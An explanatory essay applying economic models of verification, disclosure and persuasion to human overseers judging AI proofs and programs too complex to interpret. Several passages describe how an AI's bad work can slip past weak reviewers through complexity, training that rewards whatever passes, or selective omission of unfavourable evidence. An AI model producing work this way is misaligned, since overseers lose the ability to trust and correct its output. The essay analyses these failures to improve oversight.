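# Judging AI work that is genuine but too complex for a person to interpret

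## What verification models assume about the reader

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is computer code that software can check step by step. According to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, Alpöge did not yet fully understand it himself.

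The same situation arises outside mathematics. An AI system produces a program, a proof or an engineering analysis, and somebody has to decide whether to rely on it. Economists call the person who decides the principal and the better-informed party that does the work the agent. Here the principal is a human overseer and the agent is usually an AI system. The agent can hand over evidence with its work, such as source code, test logs or the text of a proof. Evidence is genuine if it is authentic and unaltered, even if nobody can understand it. Interpretation means working out what genuine evidence implies for the decision, and the verification cost is the money or time the principal spends examining that evidence.

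Economists have long studied what a principal should do about an agent who knows more. Two models from around 1980 are common starting points. In one, the principal can pay to check the agent's information. The other is about what the agent will disclose voluntarily. Both assume that a principal who sees the information will understand it. That is reasonable for a bankrupt firm's accounts or the weight of a diamond, but much less so for a proof that runs to millions of lines.

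### Paying to learn the state

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) tried to explain why so many contracts are simple. For example, a small firm's bond pays a fixed sum whatever the firm earns, and an insurance policy leaves small losses to the policyholder. In his model, one party, say a firm, has a random return that only it can see. The other, say a lender, can learn the return only if someone bears a verification cost. Before the return is known, the two agree on how much the firm will hand over and which returns will be audited. Once the firm sees its return, it announces whether the audit goes ahead.

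If the contract allowed two different payments without an audit, the firm would always choose the smaller, so the unaudited payment has to be constant. The firm must also want the audit when the contract calls for one, so the audited payment plus the audit cost has to be less than that constant. Townsend proves that the best such contract, among those without random audits, calls for an audit only when the return falls below some threshold. This is ordinary debt, in which the firm either makes a fixed payment or goes bankrupt and has its books inspected.

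In an example where the fixed payment is 40 and an audit costs 5, a firm that earns 80 pays 40 and keeps 40. A firm that earns 30 calls for the audit, loses 5 to it, pays the lender 15 and keeps 10. The firm that earns 80 doesn't also claim low earnings because the audit would expose it. The contract therefore depends on the audit revealing the return "without error", in Townsend's words.

Suppose instead that the auditor misreads the books with probability q, taking 80 for 30, and that a firm caught in a false plea owes the full 40 plus the 5 for the audit. A false plea then costs the firm 20 if the auditor misreads the books and 45 if not, or 45 − 25q on average. An honest firm pays 40. A firm that cares only about its average payment therefore does better by lying when q is greater than 1/5.

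Townsend acknowledged that his model assumes verification is perfect whenever it happens. He contrasted it with other models of the same decade in which a principal observes an agent's action with some error, and he named imperfect verification among the things that later work might add. The error in those other models came from the monitoring technology, however, and not from how well the person receiving the results could follow them. Townsend also had the informed party bear the cost of verification, remarking that this hardly matters because the terms of the deal can pass it along. The setup is usually summarized by saying that the principal pays a cost c and learns the truth.

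### Disclosure and unravelling

An agent may also volunteer its evidence. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered a single seller who knows the quality of his product, will never meet his buyers again, and may be as vague as he likes but cannot lie. Grossman showed that such a seller gains nothing by keeping quiet about a poor product.

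Suppose an item is worth 10, 20, 30 or 40 to the buyer, each with equal probability. The seller has a certificate of the exact value and can show it or withhold it. If all sellers withheld it, the buyer would offer the average, 25. Sellers whose items are worth 30 or 40 would then do better to show the certificate. That leaves only sellers at 10 and 20 withholding it, so the buyer's offer to them drops to 15. The seller at 20 then does better to show the certificate too, so the buyer concludes that any seller who withholds it has an item worth 10, and offers 10.

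This is called unravelling, and it also applies to partial disclosures. In Grossman's example, when a seller declares that a box holds "at least six apples", the buyer can infer that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A seller can always reveal his exact quality and collect its full price, so whatever he discloses in equilibrium must bring him at least that much. But if sellers of several qualities make the same disclosure, buyers will never pay the full price of the best. The best seller would therefore reveal his quality instead, then the next best, until every disclosure identifies one quality. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) is the companion paper, and the abstract of its 1979 working-paper version reaches the same conclusion about salesmen, that any product information they withhold is unfavourable to the product.

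The argument depends on the reader at the step where the seller reveals his exact quality "and collects its full price". He collects it only if the buyer can tell what the certificate certifies. If the four certificates are genuine but unreadable, the buyer cannot tell one for 40 from one for 10. The seller at 40 shows his and gets no more than anyone else, and the seller at 10 shows his too, since it can do him no harm. After all four sellers have disclosed everything they have, the buyer still knows only what he knew at the start, so he offers 25.

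Grossman recognized this case but excluded it from his result, which covers only statements that take almost no effort to communicate and check. His example of an excluded case is a doctor who wants to explain to a patient his contribution to the study of ulcers, which might take "four years' worth of medical school training". The doctor could instead say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which the patient would understand immediately but could not check. An overseer who receives a very long proof with a one-paragraph summary is in much the same position as the patient.

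For products whose quality buyers can't judge, Grossman offered warranties as a substitute. A buyer may never know how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, and a seller who offers less than full cover against breakdown leads buyers to infer low quality, just as a silent seller does. Warranties can therefore work even when the buyer can't assess the product, as long as failures appear soon and somebody can pay for them. These conditions may not hold for a subtle error in a safety analysis. The error can stay hidden for years, and an AI system has nothing of its own to pay with, so the warranty is worth only as much as the company behind it.

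Later papers list many reasons unravelling can fail. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) lists senders whose bias depends on what they know, costs of disclosure, and receivers who are unsure what evidence the sender holds. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) lists similar costs and uncertainty, along with partial verifiability, where some senders have no message that sets them apart from all the others. Neither list includes receivers who hold the evidence but cannot follow it.

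Models of partial verifiability can represent a reader who cannot tell two certificates apart. Escudé gives the sender a menu of messages she can send for each thing she might have learned, so two certificates that look the same to the reader can be treated as one message on two menus, and the mathematics still works. But the menus then depend on the reader. They change if a better mathematician reads the same file, or if the same mathematician has another month, even though the sender has learned nothing new. Real readers also misjudge some files and get others right, and it is hard to say beforehand which.

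### Authentic, obtainable, interpretable

A principal can verify the work only if the evidence is authentic and the principal can both obtain and interpret it. Evidence can easily meet some of these conditions but not others. A forged test report is easy to obtain and read but isn't authentic. A company's internal log may be authentic and easy to read but unavailable to the principal. In the opening case, the evidence is authentic and available, but human readers can't interpret it.

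In Townsend's model, paying the cost c gives the verifier access to the evidence, and the model assumes that the evidence is authentic and that the verifier can interpret it. Grossman assumes that evidence can't be forged and asks whether a seller will disclose it. Among the usual remedies, digital signatures and tamper-proof logs help with authenticity, and disclosure laws and audit rights help with access. None of them helps an overseer who already has every file, unaltered, but can't interpret them.

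A person interpreting a claim may want to know whether it is true or why it is true. For most of the history of mathematics, people learned both together because the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning, but this is no longer the case. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted in Hindustan Times, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". A milder case came two months before the Riemann proof, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page manuscript to be technically correct but had learned very little from it.

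Whether the principal needs to know why a result is correct, or only that it is, depends on the decision. Someone who only wants to use a theorem as a step in another argument does not need to know why it is true, but an engineer who must later modify a program, or judge whether an analysis still holds when conditions change, usually needs to understand why it works. Understanding why a result is correct also used to serve as a check that it is correct, and it is still one of the few checks available where no software can certify the result.

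### A reader who makes mistakes

The simplest way to relax the assumption that a principal can pay c and learn the truth is to allow for errors in reading. The principal pays c, reads the work and passes or fails it. Good work passes with probability a, and bad work with probability b. The standard models assume a perfect reader, with a = 1 and b = 0, while a reader who understands nothing has a = b. Together, a and b roughly measure legibility, meaning how accurately a given reader can judge a piece of work in a given time. Legibility therefore depends on the reader as well as the work.

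Let good work be worth 10 to the principal, let bad work cost 30, and suppose that 70% of what the agent delivers is good. A principal who accepts everything unread earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average. Rejecting everything earns 0, so without reading the principal rejects, and throws away a good deal of sound work in doing so. A principal who reads and accepts whatever passes earns

0.7 × a × 10 − 0.3 × b × 30 − c = 7a − 9b − c.

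A perfect reader gets 7 − c. The table shows the results for other readers, and its last column gives the chance that work is good once it has passed.

| Reader | a | b | Value of reading, before the cost c | Chance that passed work is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 7.0 | 100% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 95% |
| Very strict | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 97% |
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 78% |
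| Barely better than guessing | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.2 | 74% |

The principal should accept work only if it is at least 75% likely to be good, since accepting good work gains 10 and accepting bad work loses 30. A pass from the strong reader raises the probability that the work is good from 70% to 95%. A pass from the weak reader raises it to 78%, just above the threshold, so that reading is worth 0.6 − c and is not worthwhile if c exceeds 0.6. The reader in the last row learns something, but never enough to change the decision, so the reading has no value even when c is zero. The very strict reader fails most good work because it is hard to follow, but still does three times as well as the weak reader, because with these payoffs accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work.

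A weak reader does not become more useful as the agent improves. Suppose 90% of the work is good. Accepting everything unread then earns 6, while following the weak reader's verdicts earns 4.2 before the cost of reading. Even work the weak reader fails is about 86% likely to be good, so a sensible principal accepts it anyway. The reading then makes no difference, although one piece in ten is still bad and costs 30. The strong reader would earn 7.8 before the cost of reading, and remains worth paying for.

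So far the share of good work has been a fixed number, as it would be if the agent did its best and sometimes erred. But the agent's effort may respond to the reader. Say that the agent gets a reward w whenever the principal accepts, and that good work costs it e more to produce than bad. For an AI system the reward might be a training signal that depends on the overseer's approval. Good work brings the agent aw − e and bad work brings bw, so good work is the better choice only if

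(a − b) × w ≥ e.

With w = 10 and the strong reader, good work is the agent's better choice as long as the extra effort costs no more than 8. With the weak reader, that limit is only 2. If the effort costs 5, the agent earns 4 from good work and 1 from bad with the strong reader, but 1 from good work and 4 from bad with the weak reader, even though its abilities and character are the same in both cases. The very strict reader protects the principal from bad work, but good work almost never passes either. The limit is therefore only 2.8, and the agent still has little reason to do better.

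The two effects reinforce each other. Having the weak reader review the work is better than rejecting all of it only while more than two thirds of the work is good. The share started at 70%, so a small shift towards careless work is enough to make rejecting everything the best policy, and the careful agent then goes unrewarded along with the careless one. With the strong reader, reviewing is worthwhile even when the share is as low as one quarter. In principle a larger reward could make up for a weak reader, but in this example it would have to be four times the reward needed with the strong reader to get the same effort.

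Computer scientists call the stronger producer the prover and the weaker reader the verifier. The prover argues for a claim, and the verifier checks the argument. Completeness is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Soundness error is the highest probability with which the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does.

Completeness is close to a. Soundness error looks like b, but b is an average over the bad work that happens to arrive, while soundness error is the worst case over everything a prover might try. Suppose a reader catches every kind of flaw except one, and a tenth of ordinary bad work has only that flaw. Tests on ordinary work would put b at 0.1, the strong reader's figure, but the soundness error is 1. If all the bad work comes to have only that flaw, whether by the agent's design or because training rewarded whatever got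 past the reader, the value of reading falls from 5.4 − c to 6.3 − 9 − c = −2.7 − c, and the principal would lose less by accepting everything unread.

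## What to infer when the sender chose the complexity

A principal who can't follow a document can usually see that it is long or difficult. Whether that should change their opinion of the work depends on how many good producers, and how many bad ones, would have sent something just as hard to read. Complexity is unavoidable if anyone doing the job would have needed it, and chosen if the producer could have avoided it with reasonable effort.

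Suppose again that 70% of the work is good. Good producers send complex work 40% of the time and bad producers 90% of the time, because a confusing document helps them hide flaws. Out of 100 pieces, 28 are good and complex, and 27 are bad and complex. A complex piece is therefore good with probability

0.28 / (0.28 + 0.27) = 0.28 / 0.55, or about 51%.

A simple piece is good with probability 0.42 / 0.45, or about 93%. But if the task requires every producer to send complex work, complexity is not evidence about the producer, and the probability that the work is good stays at 70%.

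With the earlier payoffs of 10 for good work and −30 for bad, the principal should accept only work that is at least 75% likely to be good. A principal who accepts every simple piece and rejects every complex one now earns 0.42 × 10 − 0.03 × 30 = 3.3 on average, without understanding any of the work. A pass from the weak reader is just enough for the principal to accept a piece when everyone has to send complex work. But if good producers tend to write simply, a pass on a complex piece raises the probability that it is good only from 51% to 61%, which is too low to accept.

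Most real cases fall between these two. If half of all tasks require complex work from any producer, and producers behave as above on the other half, good producers send complex work 70% of the time and bad ones 95%. A complex piece then has a 63% chance of being good.

### Senders who could not lie

The unravelling argument should apply to readability too. If readers distrust complex documents, good producers will write simply to set themselves apart, and only the worst will have a reason to write obscurely. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested this prediction on 294 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School.

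In each of 30 rounds, a computer paired the participants at random, made one of each pair the sender and the other the receiver, and drew a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender saw the number and chose how long a report to send, from 1 to 20 entries. The computer then filled the report with that many random whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A report of length 1 showed the secret number itself. A report of length 20 was a table of positive and negative numbers, and the receiver had 60 seconds to add them up without paper or a calculator. Every report was true, so the sender controlled only how hard it was to read.

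The receiver then guessed the secret number. Senders earned more the higher the guess, from −54 units for a guess of 1 to 110 for a guess of 10, whatever the secret number was. Receivers earned 110 units for a correct guess, 102 if they missed by one, 90 if they missed by two, and less for larger misses. Since 150 units were worth a dollar, missing by one cost about five cents. After each round, both players learned the secret number, the report length and the guess. Everybody played both roles many times.

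If long reports are hard enough to read, the theory predicts that only senders with a secret number of 1 will use them. But senders used more than five entries in 57% of reports and fifteen or more in 38%.

| Secret number | Reports with 5 entries or fewer | Reports with 15 entries or more | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 72.8% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 19.0% | 61.6% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 34.4% | 39.0% | 5.2 |
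| 8 | 71.0% | 14.1% | 7.7 |
| 10 | 79.6% | 9.4% | 9.6 |

Long reports were therefore a strong sign of a low number. Senders with numbers from 1 to 3 sent at least fifteen entries 69% of the time, against 12% for senders with numbers from 8 to 10. If bad and good producers behaved like these two groups, a principal who was 70% confident that the producer was good should fall to 29% on seeing a complex document, a much bigger drop than in the example above.

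Receivers didn't lower their guesses enough. The average secret number behind a report of length 20 was 3.5, but the average guess was 4.1. Their guesses were off by 1.3 on average at that length, compared with 0.2 when the report showed the number itself. About a tenth of receivers facing the longest reports ran out of time, and the computer guessed at random for them. Without those cases, the upward bias at length 20 is still 0.48, down from 0.66.

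Senders with low numbers profited from this. Measured from the worst possible payoff, a sender with a 2 earned 71% more than if unravelling had been complete, while a sender with a 10 earned 4% less. Senders also got better at hiding with practice. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the average report length rose from 14.5 to 16.0 for a secret number of 1 and fell from 5.8 to 2.5 for a secret number of 10.

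Jin and colleagues also estimate that receivers earned 30 to 33% less than they would have under full unravelling. This loss is hard to attribute to complexity, because it was 30% for short reports and 31% for long ones, even though receivers read the short reports almost perfectly. The figure probably reflects how the calculation averages payoffs across different secret numbers. The size of receivers' errors is a better guide to the effect of complexity, and it grew about fivefold from the shortest reports to the longest.

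### Naive or overconfident

A receiver might guess too high out of what Jin and colleagues call naivety, meaning they don't realise that a long report is bad news. Or they might know this but trust their own arithmetic too much. Suppose a receiver adds up twenty numbers and gets 7. Only about 5% of the reports with fifteen or more entries came from a sender with a 7, while more than half came from senders with 1, 2 or 3. A sum of 7 is therefore more likely than usual to be an adding mistake, and the receiver should consider guessing lower, but an overconfident receiver enters 7.

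To measure naivety, the researchers asked participants at the end what the average secret number had been behind reports of 16 to 20 entries. The true average was 3.6, but the average answer was 2.5, and only 12.6% of participants answered too high. Most people were more suspicious of long reports than they needed to be, yet their guesses for those reports during the game had averaged 4.2. To measure overconfidence, the researchers gave 160 participants a test with four sums of twenty numbers, and 33.8% thought they had got more right than they had.

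The researchers then built a model of a receiver who makes arithmetic errors at the rate seen in the test, and added each bias to it in turn. The table shows how far above or below the truth guesses on long reports were on average, excluding receivers who ran out of time.

| | Secret number 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual guesses | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Model with correct beliefs | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
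| Model with naivety | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Model with overconfidence | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |

Even a receiver with correct beliefs guesses too high when the number is low, because nobody can guess below 1 and so errors are mostly upwards. Senders with the lowest numbers would therefore have got most of the benefit of long reports even if receivers had no bias. The biases matter more for middle and high numbers, where overconfidence fits the data much better than naivety.

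The evidence for overconfidence is indirect. The test had only four questions, and the model treats all receivers as one average person. In another test, the researchers told 70 participants how the secret numbers behind long reports were distributed. They still guessed 0.95 too high when the number was 1, compared with 1.33 in the game. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledge that the sample was small.

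If overconfidence is the main problem, warning overseers that producers may use complexity to hide flaws will not be enough. When the weak reader from the earlier example passes a complex piece, it is 61% likely to be good. If this reader believes they are as accurate as the strong reader, they will think it is 90% likely to be good and accept it. Acting on these passes loses 1.56 on average, while rejecting all complex work would lose nothing. The problem may be worse for proofs and large programs than for sums, since Jin and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate their performance more as tasks get harder.

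### When the best work is complex too

In the experiment, a longer report never contained more information, but in practice an expert may need the extra detail in a technical document. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, modeled how company managers write their reports, allowing for complexity that informs readers as well as complexity that obscures information.

A manager in the model learns some news about the firm and has to disclose it. Some investors are experts and the rest are not, and the share price is the average of all their estimates of the firm's value. The manager, who wants a high price, can choose between three kinds of disclosure:

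- A simple disclosure, which everyone can follow but which leaves out detail, so it gets the news across only some of the time.
- A complex and informative disclosure, which always gets the news across to experts and never to anyone else.
- An obfuscated disclosure, full of irrelevant detail, from which experts learn the news only some of the time and others never do.

All investors can see whether a disclosure is complex, but only experts can tell whether the complexity is informative.

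In one of the paper's illustrations, half of the investors are experts, and both simple and obfuscated disclosures get through 30% of the time to investors able to follow them. Each unit of good or bad news then moves the price by 0.5 if the manager discloses it in informative detail, by 0.3 if simply, and by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 if the manager obfuscates. A manager therefore discloses very good news in informative detail, to move the price as much as possible, and obfuscates very bad news, to move it as little as possible.

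When the news is less extreme, the size of the response matters less, and managers care more about what investors infer from the type of disclosure. Regulation or habit determines the type for some managers. If only these managers disclosed simply, investors would treat an uninformative simple disclosure as a sign of average news, and a manager with slightly bad news would do better by disclosing simply. In equilibrium, therefore, managers with middling news write simply, while those with very good or very bad news write complex reports.

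A complex report can be a good or a bad sign on average. In the equilibrium that always exists, managers disclose simply only when the news is moderately bad, so the price tends to rise after a complex report. A second equilibrium, in which the price tends to fall after a complex report, exists only when the average investor learns nearly as much from simple disclosure as from informative detail. If there are so few experts that the average investor learns more from simple disclosure, managers with good news always write simply, so a complex report is again a bad sign.

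Aghamolla and Smith compared this with 203,749 quarterly reports from American companies between 1994 and 2019. They measured the news by how the share price moved in the three days around each earnings announcement. Reports were hardest to read when the news was either very good or very bad, and this pattern was stronger in firms with more institutional investors, who are more likely to be experts. But the differences are small. When the firms are sorted into ten groups by their news, each group's average score on the Fog index, which rises with longer sentences and words, is roughly between 19.5 and 19.65. Firms with extreme results may also have more complicated business to report. The pattern remained when Aghamolla and Smith tried to control for this, using how complicated analysts' questions were on the firm's conference calls.

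In a reply, *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity*, Bertomeu (2023) praises the theory but objects that its main equilibrium predicts a positive market response to complexity, which he calls "counterfactual". He offers a simpler version in which simple disclosures signal good surprises, so investors are more sceptical of complexity.

The model implies that a principal's inference should depend on who else will judge the work. If the producer expects experts to examine it and their opinion affects the producer's reward, good producers have a reason to include difficult detail. Suppose 70% of producers are good, and that good producers then send complex work 90% of the time and bad producers 40%. A complex piece is good with probability 0.63 / 0.75 = 84%. If the producer's reward depends only on a principal who can't follow the detail, a good producer gains little by including it, and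 the principal has more reason to be suspicious.

In the model, unavoidable complexity can also protect producers who obfuscate. As the share of managers with no choice over their disclosures rises, experts draw weaker conclusions when they recognise obfuscation, and more of the managers who do have a choice obfuscate.

### Readers who decide how much to read

An overseer usually decides how closely to read a document. In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed a model of this choice, now known as rational inattention, in which the reader stops when understanding a little more would take more effort than it is worth.

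The usual measure of how much a reader learns is the expected reduction in uncertainty, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A principal who thinks work is 70% likely to be good has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about it. The strong reader, who passes 90% of good work and 10% of bad, removes about 0.46 bits, and the weak reader, with 60% and 40%, removes only 0.02. If each bit takes effort to acquire, a vague impression of a document takes little effort and near certainty takes a lot. A rational reader will therefore choose to accept some mistakes to save effort.

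*Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) models a sender who designs a message that takes the reader effort to understand. The sender chooses in advance how the message will depend on the facts, and the reader then decides how much attention to give it. The effect on the reader's decisions depends on what the sender wants.

When a sender only wants the work accepted, the effort of reading can force it to provide more information. Suppose a vendor designs a test, lets the principal inspect the design, and then reports whether each piece of work passed. If reading the result takes no effort, the vendor's best design passes all the good work and seven ninths of the bad. Work that passes is then exactly 75% likely to be good, which is just enough for the principal to accept it, with no gain on average. If reading the result takes effort worth 1 to the principal, the principal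 would reject everything unread rather than read such an uninformative test. The vendor therefore has to make the test stricter, passing only two thirds of the bad work. The principal now gains 1 from the test, which the effort of reading cancels out, but the number of bad pieces accepted falls from about 23 in 100 to 20. This benefits anyone else those pieces would have harmed. Bloedel and Segal find that the sender also provides more information when the effort is charged per bit, if there are only two possible states, such as good and bad.

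Bloedel and Segal find that if quality varies more finely, the sender's best strategy is instead to exploit the reader's inattention by sending detailed messages that lead the reader into mistakes. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel gives the example of an online shop that maximizes revenue by showing customers distracting detail that makes them more likely to buy poor products.

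Even a sender who wants the reader to make the right decision will leave things out. When the answer is clear, the sender just recommends accepting or rejecting, and it gives full details only for close calls. The reader then pays more attention to the cases where reading makes a difference, and makes better decisions than if the sender had disclosed everything. This result depends on the reader choosing how much attention to pay. If the amount of attention is fixed, full disclosure is best, because the reader can ignore whatever isn't useful.

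This sender also has to commit in advance to a way of reporting. Otherwise, even a sender who cares about the reader's interests will exaggerate to prevent mistakes. The reader then learns to discount the details, and the most the sender can reliably convey is whether to accept.

*Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) studies a related model in which the receiver learns nothing without making some effort. In the paper's applications, the sender does best to censor the high states, reporting poor results precisely and lumping the best ones together.

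Good producers sometimes have a reason to be obscure as well. Jin and colleagues describe a model by Perez-Richet and Prady in which a certifier, such as a credit rating agency, has to digest the evidence a producer submits. Good producers may add complexity because it can lead the certifier to lower its standard. An overseer who approves AI work on behalf of others is in a similar position to the certifier. If the overseer asks less of difficult work, more of that work will come from good producers, but only because they too are taking advantage of the lower standard.

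### Complexity that nobody intended

The senders in these models choose their disclosures to influence the reader, and most already know how good their news is. An AI system may instead write long programs or proofs because of habits it picked up in training, without knowing whether they are correct.

The Bayesian calculation still works in this case because it uses only the rates at which good and bad work turn out to be complex, and those can differ even if the AI doesn't intend it. Suppose an AI starts by writing half of its work simply and half in a complex form, regardless of quality. During training, the overseer judges the simple work as accurately as the strong reader and the complex work only as accurately as the weak reader, and training reinforces whatever passes. Of the good work that passes, 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40% is complex. Of the bad work that passes, 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) =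 80% is complex. If the AI's later work follows these proportions and 70% of it is still good, a complex piece is good with probability 0.28 / 0.52, or about 54%. After a second round of the same training, that falls to 43%. Real training is messier and also changes how much of the work is good, but the example shows how an AI can come to hide its errors in complex work without trying to.

In other cases, the principal can infer nothing from unintended complexity. If an AI writes two thousand lines where two hundred would do, whether or not the code is right, the length wastes the principal's time but isn't evidence of a flaw. Complexity may also be correlated with errors only because hard tasks produce both. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, and the AI does 90% of them well, in simple form. The other half are hard, and it does 50% of them well, always in complex form. Overall, 70% of the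 work is good, but only 50% of the complex work is. A principal who knew the task was hard should already have expected a 50% chance of good work, so the complexity shouldn't change that estimate. For the same reason, the length of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is only weak evidence that the proof is wrong, since almost any proof of a conjecture that had been open for 167 years would probably be hard to read.

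The principal should therefore compare a piece of work with what good and bad work on the same kind of task usually looks like. The principal can estimate this by giving the AI similar tasks with known answers. The estimates may not carry over to harder tasks, where the AI may write differently and nobody has an answer to check against.

An AI that isn't acting strategically also won't respond to suspicion as the unravelling argument requires. A human producer with good work has a reason to write more simply after seeing that readers distrust complex documents. An AI with fixed habits will keep sending good work in complex form, and a principal who rejects complex work will keep losing that good work. Aghamolla and Smith's managers who can't choose their disclosures are the closest equivalent in the models above, although an AI's habits can change with retraining.

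But retraining can destroy the signal. If the overseer penalizes complexity, the AI may learn to write everything more simply, including its bad work. If good and bad work are both complex 20% of the time, then simple and complex pieces are each 70% likely to be good, and the principal loses the 3.3 gained by telling good work from bad.

The AI might also shorten its work by leaving out whatever is unfavourable, and readers are not good at allowing for this either. In an experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), senders saw up to 50 pieces of genuine evidence and could show at most three. Most senders chose the most favourable pieces. Receivers knew how many pieces the sender had to choose from and were more sceptical when the number was larger, but their guesses were still too high.

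## Which parts to read when only a few can be read

An overseer who has time to read only part of a piece of work can pick the part or let the producer pick it. The producer will show the best parts, while an overseer who picks at random may miss the one part that matters. Economists have looked for rules that do better than either method.

### Two facts out of five

Glazer and Rubinstein's *Debates and Decisions* (2001) analyses a case small enough to work through by hand. A claim is good if at least three of five separate facts are favourable, and each fact is as likely to be favourable as not. A speaker knows all five facts and wants the listener to accept the claim whether or not it is good. The speaker can't forge a fact, but the listener only has time to look at two. An AI is in the speaker's position when it reports on five independent tests of its program to an overseer who can go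 through only two of them.

The five facts can turn out in 32 equally likely ways, and the claim is good in 16 of them. If any two favourable facts are enough to persuade the listener, the listener accepts the claim in all 16 good cases but also in the 10 bad cases that have exactly two favourable facts. The listener is therefore wrong in 10 of the 32 cases.

Suppose the listener puts facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and accepts a claim only when shown two favourable facts from the same group. Every good claim is still accepted, because any three favourable facts include two from the same group. A claim with exactly two favourable facts is accepted only if both are in the same group, which is true of 4 of the 10 possible pairs. The listener now errs in 4 of the 32 cases.

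Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule based on two facts from one speaker makes fewer errors. If only facts 1, 2 and 3 are favourable, the claim is good, but any pair its speaker can show is also available to a bad claim with just that pair. The listener must therefore either reject the good claim or accept a bad one. Ten good claims have exactly three favourable facts, and accepting a pair lets the listener accept at most three of them. A listener who accepts three pairs therefore rejects at least one good claim and accepts three bad ones, which makes at least four errors. Accepting fewer pairs leads to more errors, and accepting four or more means accepting at least four bad claims.

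Glazer and Rubinstein count all errors equally, but with the payoffs used earlier, 10 for accepting good work and −30 for accepting bad work, a stricter rule is better.

| The listener accepts | Good claims accepted (of 16) | Bad claims accepted (of 16) | Errors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two favourable facts | 16 | 10 | 10 | −4.4 |
| Two neighbouring facts, such as 2 and 3 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 0.9 |
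| Two from {1, 2, 3}, or both of {4, 5} | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Only {1, 2} or {3, 4} | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1.9 |

By themselves, facts 1 and 4 give the listener as much information about the claim as facts 1 and 2 do. The rule works because the listener also learns from the speaker's choice of facts. If a speaker who knows about the groups still shows facts 1 and 4, no group contains more than one favourable fact, so the claim is bad.

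### Fixing the rule in advance

The rule only works if the speaker knows it. Otherwise the speaker for a good claim might show facts 1 and 4 when facts 1 and 2 were also favourable, and the listener would wrongly reject the claim. If all speakers choose at random among their favourable pairs, any pair comes from a good claim 16 times out of 26 (62%). A listener who only wants to be right more often than not will then accept every pair and make 10 errors. Neither side can improve on this by changing its behaviour alone, but announcing the groups changes how both behave.

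The listener also has to choose the groups before seeing the facts, because anyone who has seen the two facts can always find a grouping that puts them together. An overseer who decides what would count as convincing only after reading the AI's selected evidence has the same problem.

Once speakers have adapted to the rule, the listener has no reason to break it. Facts 4 and 5 are presented together for one bad claim and at least three good ones, so the listener is right to accept. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, proved that this holds for the best rule in any such problem with finitely many cases, as long as the listener can only accept or reject.

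It can fail when the listener has a third option. To adapt an example of theirs, suppose that 40% of programs suit use A and 60% suit use B. The producer can prove that a program suits B, but nobody can prove that one suits A. The producer prefers use A to use B, and either use to rejection. The overseer gains 1 from putting a program to the right use, loses 1 from putting it to the wrong use, and gets 0 from rejecting it.

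The overseer's best rule is to use the programs with a proof for B and reject all the others. Producers of B programs then supply the proof, and the overseer earns 0.6 on average. But all the programs without a proof now suit A, and an overseer who realises this would want to use them for A. If producers expect that, those with B programs will withhold their proofs, and the overseer earns only 0.2. The rule therefore works only if the overseer is committed to rejecting programs it knows suit A.

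### Letting the report decide what to check

In these cases the speaker chose what to show. The listener may instead hear the whole claim first and then pick something to check, and being unpredictable can help the listener here. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) gives the example of a lawyer who says that two witnesses contradict each other. The judge wants to release the suspect only if they do, but has time to investigate only one witness.

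Suppose each witness could have given one of three equally likely accounts, so three of the nine combinations are consistent. The lawyer has to state what each witness said, and the judge tosses a coin to decide which witness to investigate. If both witnesses gave the same account, the lawyer has to misreport one of them, and the judge catches this half the time. The judge makes 1.5 errors on average over the nine cases. Without the coin, the best rule makes 2 errors, and the gap widens as the number of possible accounts grows.

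Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, found that a single check can sometimes reveal everything. In their main example, a firm wants to know a programmer's mathematical and coding skills, each a number between 0 and 1, but can test only one of them. The programmer knows both and wants the firm's estimate of their sum to be as high as possible.

The firm asks the programmer what share of their total skill is mathematics. If the answer is 75%, the firm gives the mathematics test with probability 75% and the coding test with probability 25%, then works out the untested skill from the tested one and the stated share. The table shows the results for a programmer with a skill of 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding, whose true share is 75%.

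| Share claimed for mathematics | Total inferred from the mathematics test | Total inferred from the coding test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 75% (true) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

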